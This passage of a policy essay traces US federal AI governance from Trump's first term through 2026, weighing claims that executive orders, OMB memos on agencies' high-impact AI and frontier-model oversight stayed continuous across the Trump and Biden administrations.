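The Trump memo then gave agencies until April 3, 2026, to document the minimum practices for high-impact AI. Under the Biden memo, no extension could have run past December 1, 2025. Agencies' compliance plans were due by September 30, 2025. FedScoop found roughly 20 of them, along with 14 of the AI strategies that the largest agencies also had to produce.

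After the April deadline, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. It listed the Departments of Labor, State and Veterans Affairs, NASA, the General Services Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency among those that had met the requirements. Others had reclassified some uses or still had steps to complete, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely.

The 2025 inventory also suggests incomplete compliance. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Agencies began publishing these inventories in January, and several added details around the April deadline, so the figure probably overstates how much was missing by then. Agencies may also have used safeguards that they did not report in the inventory.

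Agencies mostly carried their earlier risk classifications over to the new system. They labeled 445 uses as high-impact in 2025, compared with 351 labeled rights-impacting or safety-impacting in 2024, although these uses fell from 16.5 to 12.3 percent of the inventory. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years. Of these, 175 that had needed safeguards under the Biden memo were labeled high-impact in 2025, 32 that had needed them were not, and eight were labeled high-impact that had not needed them before.

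Nine of the 32 uses that dropped off were Justice Department law enforcement uses, including some that help FBI field offices sort threats. For more than half of the 32, agencies gave the reason that the AI was not a principal basis for a decision. Agencies also listed 110 uses that OMB presumed to be high-impact but that they had decided were not. Friedler told FedScoop that the phrase "principal basis" could confuse some officials and give others a loophole, because AI often informs a human decision and its weight is hard to judge. The Biden memo's general test used the same phrase, so the problem predates Trump, but his OMB gave the phrase more force by building it into the presumption.

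Agencies were still working out how to apply the rules months after the deadline. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management advised that AI used to help evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, which needs stricter safeguards, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The Trump memo lists pre-employment screening as a presumed high-impact use, but only where AI is a principal basis for the decision.

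In September, the Small Business Administration's inspector general concluded that the agency needed an AI governance board and better classification of its high-impact uses, as FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reported. The Biden memo had required such a board by May 2024, and the Trump memo by July 2025.

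## How commentators argued for continuity

Commentators have used EO 13859 and EO 13960 to support three claims, which they often run together:

1. Both presidents kept the two orders.
2. The rules for the government's own use of AI stayed similar.
3. American AI policy as a whole is continuous.

The first claim is true, as the legal record shows. The second, which depends mostly on the two OMB memos, is largely true, with exceptions such as discrimination and notice. The third is much broader because it also covers how the government treats AI companies and state laws. A speaker on a podcast from Just Security, an online law and policy journal, made a similar distinction. He divided AI policy into the government's own use of AI, its policy toward American companies, and the reach of American AI abroad, and he placed the OMB memos only in the first category.

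### Predictions before Trump took office

In July 2024, an Associated Press guide to the presidential candidates' records on AI, which Fortune (2024) carried, reported that Trump's first-term AI policies had continued under Biden. Shortly before the November election, Wong (2024) wrote in *Donald Trump and Kamala Harris Agree on One Major Issue* that Biden's order echoed Trump's two. The Atlantic ran the same article under the headline "Trump Is Threatening to Unwind AI Progress". Both headlines were reasonable, since the resemblance between the orders did not commit Trump to keeping Biden's.

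In *Harris and Trump's shared goal masks a fundamental AI policy divide* (2024), Chatham House distinguished more carefully between goals and policy. It expected either candidate to make the American lead in AI a central aim, but saw a deep split over policy. Presidents who share a goal can still write opposite rules to reach it, so a common goal is weak support for the third claim.

In December 2024, Axios suggested that Trump's promised repeal of EO 14110 might be "more of a rebrand". Agencies had already met more than 100 of the order's deadlines, and most of the order did not regulate private companies. Axios also pointed to Trump's two first-term AI orders and said that Congress had codified the first, EO 13859, in the National AI Initiative Act, though the Act covers only part of it.

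Axios wrote that Trump might overhaul two parts of Biden's policy, reports by AI developers and standards for government purchases. He did overhaul the reports. On purchases, Brookings found that Trump's OMB kept most of Biden's principles, such as encouraging competition and weighing risks before buying. But OMB added a stronger preference for American products, and Trump's order on "woke AI" later imposed new conditions on language models.

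Some of these early arguments were partly advice to the incoming administration. Axios quoted Craig Albright of BSA, a software industry group, who said Trump could build on his earlier approach. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Should Keep His New AI and Crypto Czar, David Sacks, Accountable* (2024) listed four areas where Biden's order matched Trump's stated aims: labeling deepfakes, transparency, export controls and workforce training. The center wanted Trump to push for laws on all four, which gave it a reason to stress the similarities. The center also wrote that Trump's two orders contained "ample material" on national security. That description fits EO 13859 but not EO 13960, which exempts defense and national security systems.

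### Reactions to the revocation

After Trump revoked EO 14110, journalists and lawyers looked to his first-term orders for clues about what would follow. *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies* (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025), an Associated Press report about Trump undoing Biden's work, made only the first claim, mentioning in passing that the 2019 order was "still on the books".

Axios went further on January 21, writing that Trump had "pursued similar policies to Biden's" in his two orders. The policies were similar on technical standards, workforce training and the government's own use of AI. But Biden's order was also meant to make AI developers report to the government, which neither of Trump's orders required.

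The law firm Wiley, in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025), suggested that the two orders "may be good benchmarks" for Trump's second term. Wiley was predicting continuity between Trump's two terms, not claiming that the parties agreed.

That same week, an NPR report carried by the Oregon public broadcaster OPB (2025) called Biden's order on AI data centers "a rare bit of common ground", because Trump had said he liked the idea of opening federal land to them. Trump revoked the order six months later but kept the idea.

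### The Brookings commentaries

The fullest case for continuity came from Brookings in May 2025, a month after OMB issued the Trump memo. Brookings argued that Trump set out principles in EO 13960, Biden expanded them in EO 14110 and the Biden memo, and Trump's OMB then chose to reinforce the resulting structure rather than dismantle it. It concluded that agencies and contractors could rely on their investments in AI staff and oversight to stay useful under later presidents.

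This evidence supports the second claim. But Brookings also described a "consistent through line in U.S. federal AI policy", which is closer to the third. It did not compare how the presidents treated private developers. It discussed the private sector mainly by saying that vendors rarely keep separate standards for government customers, so federal rules might influence their other products.

Brookings also made three minor factual errors. It said the continuity had lasted "almost a decade", although EO 13859 was six years old and EO 13960 was less than five. It credited both orders with the principles and the agency inventories, which come only from EO 13960. It dated the new OMB memos April 15, but OMB issued them on April 3. None of these errors affects its comparison of the memos.

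Brookings thought Trump's forthcoming AI Action Plan might reflect the same priorities. The plan, published in July 2025, credited the Trump memo with "reducing onerous rules imposed by the Biden Administration". In August, Friedler and Selbst (2025) quoted that line in *5 points of bipartisan agreement on how to regulate AI* and replied that the two memos still agreed on a great deal. Brookings published this commentary too, but its claim is narrower than the one from May. Friedler and Selbst found only "limited bipartisan continuity", confined to the government's use and purchase of AI, and described AI policy in general as an ideological battleground. They hoped legislators could build on the points of agreement, but doubted whether Trump's administration would enforce even the rules it had written.

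In their law review article, Friedler and Selbst offer the best argument for connecting the first claim to the second. They say that EO 13960 became harder to discard because Congress referred to it in statute and agencies worked under it while Biden was president. The Treasury Department and NASA, for example, wrote plans in 2022 for bringing their AI into line with the order. Officials' use of the order is a better reason to infer continuity than Biden's failure to revoke it, though many agencies did little of the required work.

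### The case against continuity

Baker McKenzie's *United States*, a briefing for the law firm's clients, argued the opposite in early 2025. The firm compared EO 14110 with EO 14179 and found that they shared only the definition of AI. Biden's order had imposed 150 requirements on more than 50 federal bodies, and Trump's contained no comparable list. Baker McKenzie called this a "decisive policy shift".

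A weakness of the comparison is that EO 14179 mostly gave instructions for a review, so it contained little that could have matched Biden's order. The first major result of that review was the Trump memo, which kept many of Biden's safeguards. Brookings also pointed out that revoking EO 14110 did not undo what agencies had done under it. These points support the second claim but offer little support for the third, because most of Baker McKenzie's examples concerned developers, consumers and employers.

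Alondra Nelson, who had helped write EO 14110, told Axios that Trump had repealed it with "no thoughtful replacement" and left Americans exposed to AI's harms. Federal safeguards had not ended, since EO 13960 was still in force, and so was the Biden memo until OMB replaced it in April 2025. But the lack of an immediate replacement for EO 14110 may have had practical effects. Eric Gastfriend, who led the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, told O'Brien and Parvini that agencies had frozen work on Biden's AI policies as soon as Trump revoked the order.

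Republicans had promised to break with Biden's AI policy. In their 2024 platform, they called EO 14110 "dangerous" and said it hindered innovation. The platform and the AI Action Plan are political documents meant to emphasize a contrast with Biden, so the text of the Trump memo is a better guide to what changed inside the government. The "onerous rules" line is still partly accurate, because OMB dropped the duties to notify people and to let them opt out.

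Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, dated the break earlier, to Biden's AI executive order. In *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI executive order*, he said that the order "quickly politicized this issue" and ended bipartisan momentum toward legislation. R Street's *AI Policy in the Trump Administration and Congress after the 2024 Elections* also accused Biden of regulating AI indirectly, through reports and agency directives. Friedler and Selbst date the polarization to Trump's second term. Both sides think there was once a consensus and blame the other party for ending it, so neither account is consistent with continuous policy from 2019 onward.

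Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, challenged the second claim. She argued that Biden's OMB had tried to use the government's buying power to improve the science of evaluating AI, so that buyers could compare systems and the public could trust them. In her view, the Trump memo does not call for such improvements and treats that science as an obstacle to adoption. Her criticism concerns the purpose of the rules, though the Trump memo still requires agencies to test high-impact AI. An agency can meet that requirement with the same test and stop pushing vendors to develop better ones.

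### Differences outside the government's own use of AI

The Biden and Trump administrations moved in opposite directions on discrimination. Biden told agencies to use existing consumer protection law against AI that was biased or invaded people's privacy. Baker McKenzie reported that the Federal Trade Commission enthusiastically brought cases against companies that had misled or harmed consumers, and predicted that enforcement over bias would decline under Trump. His administration later went further. The law firm Pillsbury noted that the Justice Department had intervened in a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. EO 13960 has no bearing on this dispute because it covers only the government's own AI.

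The presidents also disagreed about requiring reports from developers of advanced models. Biden ordered the Commerce Department to require reports on "dual-use foundation models", broadly those capable enough to pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. Cloud computing companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models. The department proposed a rule for developers under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense, but had not finalized it when Trump revoked the order.

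Industry was divided over Biden's approach. According to Axios, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz objected that his threshold, based on the computing power used in training, would make it hard for small companies to compete. But Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, wrote to Trump that the most advanced models should be tested.

State AI laws became a third point of conflict. In EO 14365 of December 2025, Trump created a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and he threatened to withhold broadband and other federal funding from states with laws his administration considers "onerous". Biden's order had no comparable provision. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reported Trump's argument that Chinese companies could get approval in one place while American companies had to seek it in many. Washington Examiner's *Feds’ approach to AI could change significantly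 in the next Trump administration* had made a similar case against a patchwork of state rules, citing about 750 pending bills.

This conflict does not follow party lines. CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership* argued that Trump's order was out of step with the public and with prominent members of both parties. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that members of Congress from both parties had pushed for more AI regulation. The parties in Congress may therefore agree more than the two presidents do, which an argument based only on executive orders would not show.

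### The June 2026 order

In June 2026, Trump moved closer to Biden on one of these points, government access to advanced models before release. EO 14409 directed officials to design a classified test of how well AI models can carry out or defend against cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency uses the test to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing.

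Lawyers disagreed about how far the order departed from earlier policy. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) called it a "marked change" from Trump's largely hands-off approach. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) saw "elements of continuity" with 2023, when Biden's White House persuaded leading developers to promise safety tests before releasing their systems. They noted that Trump had shifted the focus to cybersecurity and pointedly contrasted his approach with Biden's.

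The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights rejected both readings in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026). It considered the classified test a stronger basis for reviewing models than anything in EO 14110, but thought Trump had wasted it by making participation voluntary. In a longer analysis in Just Security, the center noted that Trump had pulled an earlier draft in May, hours before he was due to sign it, over worries that it would slow American companies in their race with China. A separate Just Security article gave less weight to the ban on licensing because Trump could not lawfully have created a licensing system without authority from Congress.

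The framework soon looked less voluntary. On June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and Fable, two advanced models from the AI company Anthropic, making them unavailable to the public until July 1. Two weeks after the controls began, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and released it widely only after officials agreed.

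Critics from different political camps concluded that Trump had created a licensing system in practice. They included the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), and the liberal Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Center for American Progress called Biden's requirements for AI and cloud companies small in comparison. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), some in the industry now missed Biden's style of regulation.

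These events weaken the idea that Republican presidents leave AI companies alone while Democratic ones regulate them. They are also poor evidence for the third claim. Both administrations wanted to know about powerful models before the public could use them. But Biden's Commerce Department published its proposed rule, while Trump's officials negotiated with companies one at a time. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported in October that the Trump administration had still not released its framework, so outsiders cannot compare its terms with Biden's.
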